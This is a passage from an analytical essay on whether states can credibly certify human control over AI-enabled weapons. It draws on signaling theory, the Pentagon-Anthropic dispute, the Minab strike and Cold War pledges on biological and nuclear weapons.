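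They conclude that reputation alone is probably too weak to tie a government's hands, since the penalty has to exceed everything an aggressive government could gain from domination. If the penalty were that large, both kinds of government would make the promise and keep it. The rival still would not know which kind it was dealing with, but it would no longer need to. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats Fearon's tying hands as commitment and his sinking costs as signaling. A promise to keep officers in charge can work purely as a commitment, but a certificate that they are already in charge has to be true when the government issues it.

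Patell and Guest find that sunk costs can't separate restrained governments from aggressive ones. A restrained government would accept a sunk cost up to the cost of a preventive war to avoid one. An aggressive government would accept that much plus whatever it expected to gain from domination. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore also deter the restrained one, as in the example with 10 and 30. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

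Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising, because the state stands to lose something tangible whether or not voters or allies punish it. Their main example is escrow, in which a third party holds assets that the United States would forfeit if it broke its promise. If the third party returned the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to break its promise. They therefore suggest housing many American AI chips in a country where Washington has little control. Americans could keep using the chips remotely, so the arrangement could last indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy the chips after a violation. It is unclear how many chips would be enough, and a state powerful enough to dominate its rivals might be able to take them back by force.

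More drastic measures would try to make aggression impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. A rival that was sure aggression was impossible would be completely reassured. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's parameters can cheaply undo the refusals. The rival would also have to rule out secret systems. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree today to their most speculative mechanisms, which include a switch that cuts power to military data centers if sensors detect an American first strike.

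This argument assumes the worst case. In practice, rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that it would use one to destroy them. They may also expect to catch up. A signal then only has to reduce their fear enough to make preventive war unattractive, a goal Patell and Guest consider much more achievable.

Certificates for today's weapons are an easier case still. A government deciding how close its patrol planes should fly to a rival's missile battery isn't risking its survival. The gains from lying are smaller, so ordinary penalties could outweigh them, and Patell and Guest's pessimism about the size of penalties mostly doesn't apply. Their objection to sunk costs still applies, because it requires only that the liar have more to gain, however small the gain.

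### The problem of checking returns

The approval step costs a non-complying state 35 only if it really adopts the step. It could instead install a console, put an officer in front of it and tell her to approve whatever appears. If the imitation costs 3 and the rival can't distinguish it from the real step, the state gains 27 by certifying falsely. To distinguish them, the rival would need engagement logs or time inside the command post, the access that self-certification was supposed to make unnecessary.

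The most serious objection to pairing certificates with costly acts is that the acts most closely tied to oversight take place inside command posts and software, where outsiders can't see them. Outsiders can see new buildings, budgets and ceremonies, but a careless state can pay for those too. The accompanying act has to be visible and place a greater burden on careless states because they are careless.

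A rival that sees the act may still misread the reason for it. Yoder gives the example of China's push for control of the South China Sea, which could be about natural resources, military power, trade routes or national identity. These motives have different implications for the United States, and China has an incentive to stress the ones that worry Washington least. Similarly, a government might keep officers in charge of its drones because it fears accidents, because its software is still unreliable or because it doesn't trust junior commanders. If the reason is unreliable software, the officers may lose their role as soon as the software improves.

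### Which acts pass

Setting up a test organization probably does not make a certification informative. Patell and Guest note that research spending may reveal little about a government's intentions if the government would have spent the money anyway, and every military wants weapons that work. Hiring permanent oversight staff fails for much the same reason, unless the staff can block a weapon. That power mainly burdens a government that wants to field weapons the staff would reject. But a rival would have to know that the staff had used it, and such decisions are usually secret.

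A statute is more credible than an executive order, at least in the United States, because it binds later presidents. Foreign governments can also read it and would notice if Congress repealed it. *Getting Your Message Across*, a Boston College dissertation, argues that policymakers believe an adversary's reassurances when its leaders have visibly given up some control over domestic politics. A president who signed a law limiting how the military uses AI would meet that test. Chinese leaders would find it harder to meet the test by passing a law, since they control the legislature and the courts.

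The wording of a statute would matter a great deal. Patell and Guest discuss a 2014 bill that would have required presidents to consult Congress about combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" and expected to last more than a week. An attack by autonomous weapons might involve no soldiers and last only an hour, so such a bill might not cover it. Secrecy can also weaken a statute. The secretary of defense can restrict information about some highly classified programs to a handful of people in Congress, and Patell and Guest suggest barring this for weapons derived from AI. Foreign governments would still not see how the programs worked, but more people outside the Pentagon could notice a violation.

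A forfeitable deposit creates the right incentives, but somebody has to decide whether the state has broken its word. If the promise is that an officer approves each strike, the judge needs the same logs the rival was not allowed to see. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if a participant reported significant non-performance, United Nations sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A similar rule for military AI would spare the rival from proving a violation. But it would also let a hostile rival take an honest state's deposit with a false accusation, so complying states would be reluctant to pay one.

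Deposits work better for promises that outsiders can check from a distance, such as keeping autonomous boats out of a strait. Accepting this limit can be informative even without a deposit, because a navy that still has plenty of crewed ships gives up little, while one that has replaced its crews with software would leave the strait undefended. The limit also reduces the danger from poor oversight. However, accepting it shows how much a state depends on automation rather than how well it supervises that automation, and a careful navy may depend on autonomous boats too.

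A promise to pay for mistakes may be the act that comes closest to passing. Suppose a certifying state agrees to pay 20 for every foreign ship or aircraft that its AI-enabled weapons hit by accident, whether or not an officer approved the shot. If a complying state expects one accident in ten years, it would pay an average of 2 a year.

 

A careless state whose weapons cause seven accidents every four years would pay an average of 35 a year. If being believed is worth 10 a year to the complying state and 30 to the careless one, only the complying state gains by making the promise.

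This doesn't require anyone to inspect a command post, because outsiders can see a sunken ship but not an officer's judgment. Such payments have some precedent. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988. A standing promise would also give a finance ministry a reason to ask how good the military's oversight was before the government certified it.

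The accident rates are invented, and real accidents may be too rare for a government to know its own rate. A careless government that thought itself careful would sign too. The promise would also mean little in a war, when neither side would expect the other to pay. A deposit held abroad would help if a government refused to pay in peacetime, but the two sides would still have to agree on whose drone had fired.

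## Whether a false certification would be exposed

Two analysts can agree on how badly an exposed lie would hurt a government and still disagree about whether to trust its certificate, because one of them thinks the lie would never come out. In the condition for lying, *V* > *e* × *c*, if the chance of exposure (*e*) is near zero, even an enormous penalty (*c*) does little to deter lying. Sceptics and believers in reputation therefore disagree about *e* before they consider how voters, allies or rivals would react.

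The news would also have to be about what officers do at their consoles, because evidence that a weapon exists, that it failed or that the army bought more of it does not show that a certificate of human approval was false.

### Leaks and official inquiries

Whistleblowers are probably the best source on what happens at the console, because some of them work there. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to work and can test a wide range of claims, including claims about how developers build their models. But the paper assumes that governments are strongly committed to cooperating. A self-certifying state has not agreed to let anyone interview its officers, so its rival depends on people who talk without permission.

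Leakers disclose what they happen to have. On November 30, 2026, the two officials setting up the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters for its scattered drone programs, sent a one-page memo to senior leaders. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) made its contents public two days later. According to the memo, the command should begin operating by October 1, 2027, its mission is to build cheap unmanned forces quickly, and the defense secretary can delegate authorities he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. A Chinese analyst would learn from this that the Pentagon is in a hurry, but Vincent reports nothing in the memo about who must approve a strike. Many people could also leak a memo addressed to every combatant commander, whereas only a handful may ever read one drone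 unit's engagement records.

Legislators can demand documents that have not leaked. Under a 2023 law, the defense secretary must notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain it, so Congress should hear about the pending rewrite even if the public does not. A later law requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the United States has approved and deployed. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes both requirements. They could expose a certificate that claimed a review nobody had carried out, but would be less effective against a false claim about daily practice, because the department writes the reports itself. The GAO's October review produced admissions that few governments would volunteer, but it covered only ten projects and was limited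 to what the respondents knew.

The Pentagon's inspector general has better access and could in principle compare engagement logs with a certificate. But the law lets the secretary stop an inquiry that involves sensitive operational plans, provided he gives Congress his reasons. The president can also dismiss the inspector general, as Trump did with Robert Storch in January 2025.

### What a contractor can see

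The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, suggests that the companies that supply the software are less able to notice a false certificate than one would expect, and that they face serious consequences if they object.

Anthropic's terms for military users banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. Anthropic refused to drop the two bans, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, which shut it out of military work.

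The lawsuits that followed put months of private emails on the record. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites exchanges in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an under secretary that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. Rivals can also see that the Pentagon would not accept a contractual bar on that use. The record shows which permissions the Pentagon wanted, but not what it has done with them. In April, the Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that the department was running Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon.

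Anthropic could not have settled whether a certification was false. The court found that the company cannot directly see how the military uses Claude and has no technical means of enforcing its terms. The military version records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. It does seem to have heard about one sensitive operation, the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court, it raised concerns with Palantir, another contractor, about its technology's role in the raid. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) adds that Anthropic thought the Pentagon had misunderstood the episode. The under secretary nevertheless cited it as a reason to doubt that the company would keep its software running.

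Anthropic estimates its losses from the designation in the billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In August the district court struck down one version of the designation and concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company. In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another version, made under a different law. The dissenting judge warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case.

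Until it does, a contractor who suspects that an American certificate is false has a strong reason to keep quiet. A rival can see this too, and should trust the certificate a little less. But a supplier did sue the defense ministry in open court and partly won, which is hard to imagine in China.

### Accidents, captured weapons and spies

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Maven, the American military's AI targeting system, had recommended the site. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who said that outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike (cited in Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike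 on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*).

The military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility that month, although Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and begun using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

Nobody could hide the ruined school, but finding out how the target had reached the missile crews depended on officials who talked about a review their department had not published. The most important fact for a certificate, whether an officer had a real chance to reject the target, was still unknown in late October, when the retired general David Petraeus said only that he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). If this could not be established after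 eight months, a UN inquiry and a major press investigation, then *e* is probably low for this kind of claim, even in an open state. Minab is only one wartime case, though, and after a peacetime shooting between rivals, both sides would have recordings to compare.

Captured weapons are better evidence of what a weapon can do than of how its operators used it. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency published a list of parts from the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could search for and select targets by itself. The parts included a small computer powerful enough to run image-recognition software. This is decent evidence of the drone's abilities, but a Russian officer might still have picked every target. Behavior in battle is also ambiguous. A drone that continues its attack after jamming cuts its radio link may be choosing its own target, or it may be flying to one that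 its operator marked earlier.

A foreign intelligence service might obtain the logs by hacking a command post or recruiting somebody in it. But publishing them could expose the source, so the service may keep them secret. Its government would then stop believing the certificate, while voters, allies and everyone else would go on believing it. The government that lied would lose only what that one rival can withhold. Spying is therefore better at protecting the spying government from being fooled than at deterring others from lying.

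### Why supervision is hard to see from outside

*Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, argues that whether states can check a technology depends on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and it determines how much inspectors need to see. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how many other secrets inspectors would learn in the process. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies by these properties and compared their arms control outcomes.

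| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognize | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections |
| Military use hard to recognize | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but states let inspectors in because the plant reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. By contrast, the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because systems built for other missions could also attack satellites, and that inspections might disclose too much. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose military uses are hard to distinguish and whose inspection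 would reveal too much. They expect military AI to end up there because the signs of its military use lie deep in the software, and the same software will run through much of the armed forces and the economy.

Their theory uses physical appearance, method of development, pattern of deployment and speed of conversion to judge how easily military uses can be distinguished from civilian ones. A rival judging a certificate has the harder task of distinguishing supervised from unsupervised use of the same weapon. A battery that waits for an officer's approval and one that doesn't may look identical, come from the same factory and stand on the same hill. Turning a merchant ship into a warship takes substantial work, but someone could switch the battery to unsupervised use by changing a setting.

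Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states in the dead zone try to manage behavior instead of capabilities, which means watching the effects of what others do. They concede that a state can then respond only after the damage is done. The approach is still useful for certificates that describe behavior an outsider can observe.

### Open and closed states

Suppose a false certification could be exposed in six ways: through whistleblowers, official watchdogs, contractors, accident inquiries, battlefield evidence or foreign spies. If each independently has a 5 percent chance of exposing it during the life of the certificate, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. In a closed state where only battlefield evidence and foreign spies could expose it, the chance is 1 − 0.95², or just under 10 percent.

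In the earlier example with a penalty of 40, the open state's 26 percent chance of exposure deters every deliberate liar, so its certificate would raise its rival's estimate from 0.40 to 1. The closed state's 10 percent chance deters none, so a certificate with identical wording would leave the estimate at 0.40. Openness makes a certificate both more binding and more informative because fewer liars dare to issue one.

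The real gap is surely smaller. The six routes are not independent. Congressional hearings often start with a leak, and a government that frightens one kind of witness may frighten the others. Secrecy rules also make parts of an open state's military nearly as closed as its rival's.

An open state's certificate can also gain credibility with age, because its institutions are more likely to expose a false one, even if the error was honest. This holds only if nobody has changed the practice or the software in the meantime. Suppose 40 states that comply and 42 that don't have certified, so a rival estimates a 0.49 probability that any one of them complies. If these are open states whose institutions would expose 60 percent of false certificates within five years, about 17 false ones remain unexposed after that time, and the estimate for a state with a clean record rises to 0.70. If they are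 closed states that would expose 10 percent, about 38 remain and the estimate rises only to 0.51.

An open state also produces more bad news about itself. Nearly everything publicly known about gaps in military AI oversight concerns the United States. Analysts should therefore compare each country's scandals with the number its institutions could be expected to expose. If they only counted scandals, they would conclude that China supervises its weapons better. The American gaps are still real, and they give a rival good reason to lower its estimate of American oversight.

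Closed states expose some of their own officials. In October 2025, China's defense ministry announced that the Communist Party had expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. The ministry accused them of serious crimes involving very large sums of money but gave almost no details. If the party punished an officer for letting software choose targets, foreigners might learn his name but not why he was punished.

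### Three meanings of "human control"

A government that expects leaks can protect itself by certifying something no leak could contradict. "Human control" suits this purpose because the phrase can refer to at least three arrangements.

| Meaning | What the person does | What would prove the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each strike | Selects the target before the weapon fires | A shot that nobody ordered |
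| Approving a plan | Decides when, where and why to use the weapon, which then finds its own targets | A mission that nobody authorized |
| Being able to intervene | Watches the weapon and can stop it | A stop button that failed, or an empty chair |

Military writers say a human is "in the loop" when a person approves each attack, and "on the loop" when a person supervises the weapon and can intervene. The Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" can be met without either. According to the Congressional Research Service, a person has to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously. Even the Pentagon directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows the operator to select a group of targets instead of a single one. A foreign official who heard that Americans exercise human judgment, and assumed that an officer approves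 each shot, would be mistaken even though nobody had lied to him.

Even under the strictest meaning, an officer could approve whatever the screen recommends. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Maven project, warned in September that advanced models increase automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he argued that the gravest nuclear risks may come from AI shaping what commanders believe rather than from its having authority over the weapons. An officer who has approved 100 out of 100 recommendations may be careful and have excellent software, or she may have stopped looking, and her approval record would be the same either way. An auditor could find out by planting obvious errors among the recommendations during an exercise and counting how many she rejects,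 but a rival could not run that test.

Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the American military said humans make the final decisions when it uses AI in the conflict. If Petraeus is right about Minab, that statement was true on the day of the strike, and so was everything Bloomberg reported about overreliance on AI. Had Washington certified before the war that a human decides on every strike, the deaths of more than 150 people would not have shown the certification to be false, so an audience angry about the deaths could not have identified a breach to punish.

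### A pledge that someone could break

Suppose a government promises that its forces exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. No single event would clearly break this promise. A breakable version has to name a weapon, an action and a time:

> Unless we have publicly declared hostilities, none of our air-defense batteries will fire at an aircraft until the battery's targeting radar has tracked the aircraft for 30 seconds and an officer has ordered the shot. If a battery fires sooner or without an order, we will say so publicly within 72 hours.

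Many military aircraft carry receivers that detect when a targeting radar locks on. If a missile followed ten seconds later, the pilot's government would have a recording that contradicted the pledge, and it could publish the recording without exposing a spy. Vaynman and Volpe would have states watch this kind of behavior. Outsiders could not check whether an officer gave the order, but the crew would know, and the government would struggle to explain a leaked log that showed no order. Under the 72-hour rule, a government that concealed an unordered shot would commit a separate breach by the fourth day, whatever an inquiry later found about the cause.

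The pledge has weaknesses. Software could wait 30 seconds and then fire, with an officer approving by reflex. An attacker would know it had half a minute before the system fired. A single malfunction could make an honest government appear to have lied, so some governments with good oversight would refuse to sign.

A precise pledge may be worth having even if fewer states sign it. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of 100 states comply. If all 40 and 42 of the other 60 would sign a vague pledge, a rival should put the probability that a signatory complies at 0.49. If only 20 complying states and 3 others would sign a precise pledge, that probability rises to 0.87. Refusing to sign the precise pledge would count against a state, but not decisively, because 20 of the 77 states that refuse do comply. A rival should therefore lower its estimate for a state that refuses from 0.40 to about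 0.26.

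## How rivals have read unverifiable pledges before

The calculations so far assume that a rival estimates *r* and *q* sensibly and then applies Bayes' rule. Governments have often not read each other's unverifiable promises this way. In the history of biological weapons, they have both believed false pledges and dismissed true ones.

### Biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work in the field to defense. He did not ask the Soviet Union for anything in return. According to *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), the United States began destroying its stocks and converting its facilities in July 1971, with wide press coverage, to make the promise believable. It also invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted site, and he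 accepted.

Nixon's pledge to give up biological and toxin weapons was essentially true, although a Senate committee learned in 1975 that CIA officers had, without his knowledge, kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin they were supposed to destroy. Sergei Rogov, a senior Russian academic, later told Western researchers that the Soviet military would still not have believed the pledge, whatever the Americans did to prove it.

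The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It banned the weapons but provided no inspectors, so signing was little more than self-certification. The Soviet Union signed and then enlarged its program, hiding much of it inside a civilian organization called Biopreparat. Soviet planners who knew that their own government would sign and cheat may have assumed that any government would, which in the formula means setting *q* at 1 for everyone.

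The United States largely trusted the Soviet signature on the Biological Weapons Convention, but it risked little by doing so. Nixon was privately dismissive of the convention, and his National Security Council had already concluded that biological weapons were of little use for retaliation. The United States would probably have given them up even if it had known that Moscow was cheating. The convention is therefore good evidence of how thoroughly an unverifiable pledge can deceive a rival, but weaker evidence of how much harm comes from believing one.

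The lie also lasted a long time. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. A defector described the biological weapons program to the British in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Settling the matter took an accident, an insider and a change of regime, even though the program employed tens of thousands of people. A false claim about who approves a drone's targets would involve far fewer people, so it could be harder to expose.

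### The Soviet no-first-use pledge

In June 1982 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, read the UN General Assembly a message from Leonid Brezhnev promising that the Soviet Union would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. The promise came with no visible change in Soviet forces, and outsiders could not read Soviet war plans.

The Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first suited Moscow because the Warsaw Pact had more tanks and troops in Europe than NATO, which relied on the threat of nuclear first use to make up the difference. The pledge put pressure on NATO to promise the same, and the Soviet Union had this reason to make the pledge whether it meant to fight without nuclear weapons or planned to use them first. The Reagan administration treated the pledge as propaganda, and NATO kept its option to use nuclear weapons first. This is the response one would expect from Fearon's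 argument.

East German military files that came to light after 1990 are mixed evidence on whether the pledge was sincere. They describe Warsaw Pact exercises with early and heavy nuclear strikes, which seemed to vindicate the Americans. But an exercise is not a war plan, and many of the scenarios assumed that NATO had already fired or was about to. The most notorious document, a map for an exercise called "Seven Days to the River Rhine", dates from 1979, three years before the pledge. Former Soviet officers also told American interviewers that by the 1980s the general staff much preferred to keep a war conventional. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993, when its conventional forces were deteriorating. That is about equally consistent with a pledge that was sincere while it was convenient and one that was never sincere.

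### Gorbachev in 1985, Bush in 1991

In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons. The halt lasted 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests. Seismographs could detect all but the smallest Soviet explosions, so Washington had little reason to doubt that the testing had stopped, but it did doubt Gorbachev's motives. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had finished their tests and wanted to keep the Americans from catching up. Some officials thought the real target was Reagan's missile defense program, and a 1986 Soviet document cited by Bidgood and Revill suggests they were at least partly right.

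Gorbachev's private letter reached Reagan only a day before Soviet television announced the moratorium, which American officials took as a sign that he was playing to the public. They also remembered that Nikita Khrushchev had begun a similar moratorium in 1958 and abruptly ended it three years later. According to Jack Matlock, later the US ambassador in Moscow, they were determined never to be fooled again.

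In 1985, Washington still held Moscow's 1961 breach against it. The prospect of being distrusted for that long should encourage leaders to be honest, but Khrushchev, who decided on the breach, had lost power in 1964. The distrust in 1985 affected Gorbachev, who had no part in the decision.

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines, and stand its bombers down from alert. He said it would do so whatever the Soviet Union did. Gorbachev replied with a similar list on October 5, although there was no treaty or inspection. A student policy paper by Lubianetsky (2024), *New Nuclear Age, New Nuclear Problems*, puts the total withdrawn from service at about 17,000 weapons.

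The American cuts were real. American officials later complained that Russia had not destroyed all the warheads it had promised to, but neither side had agreed to inspections, so nobody could check whether this was true.

Bush gave up little by making his pledge. The Navy already wanted to get rid of the nuclear missiles on its surface ships, and Bush's national security adviser thought one of the canceled missiles was "a terrible program". The federal deficit was about $200 billion, so Bush was already looking for savings. He also had a strong motive that Moscow could see. A failed coup in August had raised alarm about who controlled the Soviet arsenal, and Bush hoped Gorbachev would respond by locking up his own short-range weapons. Under a theory that judges credibility by sacrifice, this would be a weak signal. Gorbachev believed the pledge anyway, perhaps because he could see why Bush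 would want to keep it.

Gorbachev may also have believed Bush's offer because an American diplomat briefed him that morning and Bush then telephoned him, or because the two men had worked together for years. Bidgood and Revill do not think the evidence can separate these explanations. Gorbachev's foreign policy aide, Anatoly Chernyaev, recorded that many senior officials doubted the offer was genuine. Money may have helped persuade them, since a Soviet official estimated that matching cuts would save about 11 billion roubles. If so, they may have agreed to the cuts while still doubting Bush.

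### China's no-first-use policy

On the day of its first nuclear test, in October 1964, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. For decades its forces were consistent with that promise. China had few warheads and stored them apart from their missiles, so a surprise attack would have been slow to prepare and unlikely to disarm the United States.

American officials have doubted China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first for years. In its 2024 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon judged that Beijing would probably consider a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened its nuclear forces. It estimated that China had more than 600 warheads and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. The buildup makes the pledge much less believable, even though it does not break it. Any move toward launching missiles on warning of an attack has the same effect, because a government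 that fired on a faulty warning would break its pledge while believing it had kept it.

The wording of China's no-first-use pledge also leaves gaps. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy who contributed to Bidgood and Revill's study, wants the United States to ask China how it distinguishes between using a nuclear weapon, testing one and firing a demonstration shot in a crisis. He also wants it to ask how to prohibit threats of first use. He thinks asking these questions would achieve more than dismissing the pledge.

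Nobody can yet tell whether China's no-first-use pledge is true. China has kept it for 62 years, but no other country has used a nuclear weapon in that time either, including those that openly reserve the right to strike first. A state would have the same record whether or not it meant the promise, so the record should barely change a rival's estimate of whether China meant it. A clean record under a human-control pledge would be uninformative for the same reason if no crisis had ever given the government a motive to break it.

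Doubts about no-first-use pledges extend beyond the United States. In the concluding chapter of *Declaratory Diplomacy* (Krepon, Drezin and Newbill 1999), a collection from the Stimson Center think tank in Washington, Krepon and Drezin observe that China's pledge did not reassure India because China's nuclear posture and plans were opaque. India then adopted its own no-first-use policy, which did not reassure Pakistan.

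### Nine Soviet signals

Stories like these can support almost any theory, so some researchers have compared cases more systematically. In *Getting Your Message Across*, his 2021 dissertation at Boston College, Andrew Bowen examined why American leaders believed some Soviet reassurances and not others. He used archives to reconstruct how presidents and their closest advisers judged nine signals sent after Stalin's death. He chose signals that the standard theory would count as costly, to give that theory its best chance.

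| Soviet signal | Kind of signal | Did American leaders believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament proposal, May 1955 | Tying hands | No |
| First strategic arms talks (SALT I) | Tying hands | Yes |
| Second strategic arms talks (SALT II) | Tying hands | Yes |
| Troop cut, 1956 | Sunk cost | No |
| Troop cut, 1960 | Sunk cost | Yes |
| Troop cut, 1988 | Sunk cost | Yes |
| Treaty to withdraw from Austria, 1955 | Reducing risk | No |
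| Basic Principles Agreement, 1972 | Reducing risk | No |
| Helsinki Accords, 1975 | Reducing risk | Yes |

Sacrifice alone was evidently not enough to convince the Americans. Bowen argues that they also looked at who would bear it. An autocrat can usually make the population bear the consequences of a failed policy, so a sacrifice by the country does not prove much about its leader. If he defies his own generals or security services, he risks his job, and a rival has better reason to think he is serious.

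The clearest example is the Helsinki Accords, in which Western Europe insisted on provisions for human rights and the freer movement of people and information. Brezhnev accepted them even though the KGB feared they could cause unrest at home. Henry Kissinger, who had once remarked that he would not care if the text were in Swahili, concluded that the Soviets were sincere.

A pledge can be unconvincing because it is too risky for the leader who makes it. When Gorbachev announced deep cuts in Soviet forces in 1988, American officials thought he was sincere but worried that hardliners would overthrow him and reverse the policy. A concession is also unconvincing if the leader had no choice. In the 1950s, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles often attributed Soviet concessions to weakness.

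The theory does not fit every case. Nixon's administration largely ignored the Basic Principles Agreement, a set of general rules for superpower conduct, even though Bowen thinks Soviet leaders took a political risk to get it. Rivals could also believe a signal without trusting the country that sent it. In 1960, American officials accepted that Khrushchev's troop cut was genuine but remained just as wary of Soviet intentions.

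Bowen's study is limited as evidence about certificates in two ways. He judged all nine signals to be sincere, so the study can't show whether the Americans would have believed a liar who took similar risks, although he thinks few autocrats would risk their position on a lie. He also chose the cases to include both successes and failures, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often governments judge such signals correctly.

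Scholars disagree even about whether the Austrian treaty worked as a signal. Bowen counts it as one the Americans misread. Deborah Welch Larson, who wrote the Soviet-American chapter for Krepon and colleagues, treats it as a success. President Eisenhower had named the treaty as one of the deeds that would show good faith, and after the Soviets agreed to it he went to the first summit of the Cold War. Both accounts could be right, since Eisenhower may have rewarded the deed while his advisers went on doubting the motive. But if two scholars who have read a government's archives can disagree about what it believed, a foreign ministry will find it hard to judge in real time whether its own certificate has worked.

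If Bowen is right, a Chinese certificate would be more believable if Chinese generals had visibly opposed it. But the Communist Party hides such disagreements, so Xi Jinping could take a real risk to restrain his own forces and get no credit for it in Washington. Bowen studied only how a democracy reads an autocracy, and warns that his findings may not hold in reverse.

### Who does the reading

The formula for updating beliefs treats a government as a single receiver, although it contains many. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) compares how political leaders and intelligence agencies judged an opponent's intentions in three periods: Britain facing Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration facing the Soviet Union, and the Reagan administration facing Gorbachev. The book draws on interviews with former officials and thousands of archival documents.

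Leaders gave most weight to vivid information, especially their own impressions from meetings, and to whatever fitted their existing beliefs. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler could be relied upon once he had given his word. Meeting Gorbachev also changed Reagan's mind, with better results. Intelligence agencies, which spent most of their time counting the opponent's military capabilities, put more weight on those. Neither group relied on costly signals as consistently as the theory predicts.

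A president could therefore believe a certificate that his analysts would not. If Xi explained China's rules for military AI to an American president over dinner, the president might be reassured. His analysts would want to know how many autonomous drones China was building, which a statement about supervision would not change. Chamberlain's letter is a reason not to assume that the president would judge better than the analysts.

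Prior attitudes matter among ordinary people too. In *The Price of Peace* (2020), Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Rathbun ran two survey experiments on how Americans read signals related to the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement. The people most likely to become more trusting were those who had needed the least reassurance. Costly signals pushed hawks and doves further apart.

The formula predicts otherwise if everyone agrees on *q*. If a dove puts the probability that a rival complies at 0.6 and a hawk puts it at 0.2, and both expect every complying state to certify and put the false-certification rate at 0.2, a certificate raises the dove's estimate by 0.28, to 0.88, and the hawk's by 0.36, to 0.56. The gap between them shrinks from 0.40 to about 0.33.

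But hawks and doves probably don't agree on *q*. If the hawk thinks that 90 percent of non-complying states would certify anyway, she moves only from 0.20 to 0.22, and the gap grows to 0.66. Kertzer and his colleagues attribute the pattern to motivated reasoning, in which people accept evidence that suits them. The arithmetic suggests that it could also arise without bias, if hawks and doves disagree about how often the other side lies. Either way, a certificate aimed at a rival's hardliners is likely to reassure others but not the hardliners themselves.

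### Signals from nuclear programs

The least encouraging evidence for costly signals comes from countries that could build nuclear weapons. Their plants also have civilian uses, so outsiders have to guess what these countries intend, and sometimes guess wrong. In July 1972 an American diplomatic telegram reported that India had no plans to develop nuclear weapons, and India set off a nuclear explosion less than two years later.

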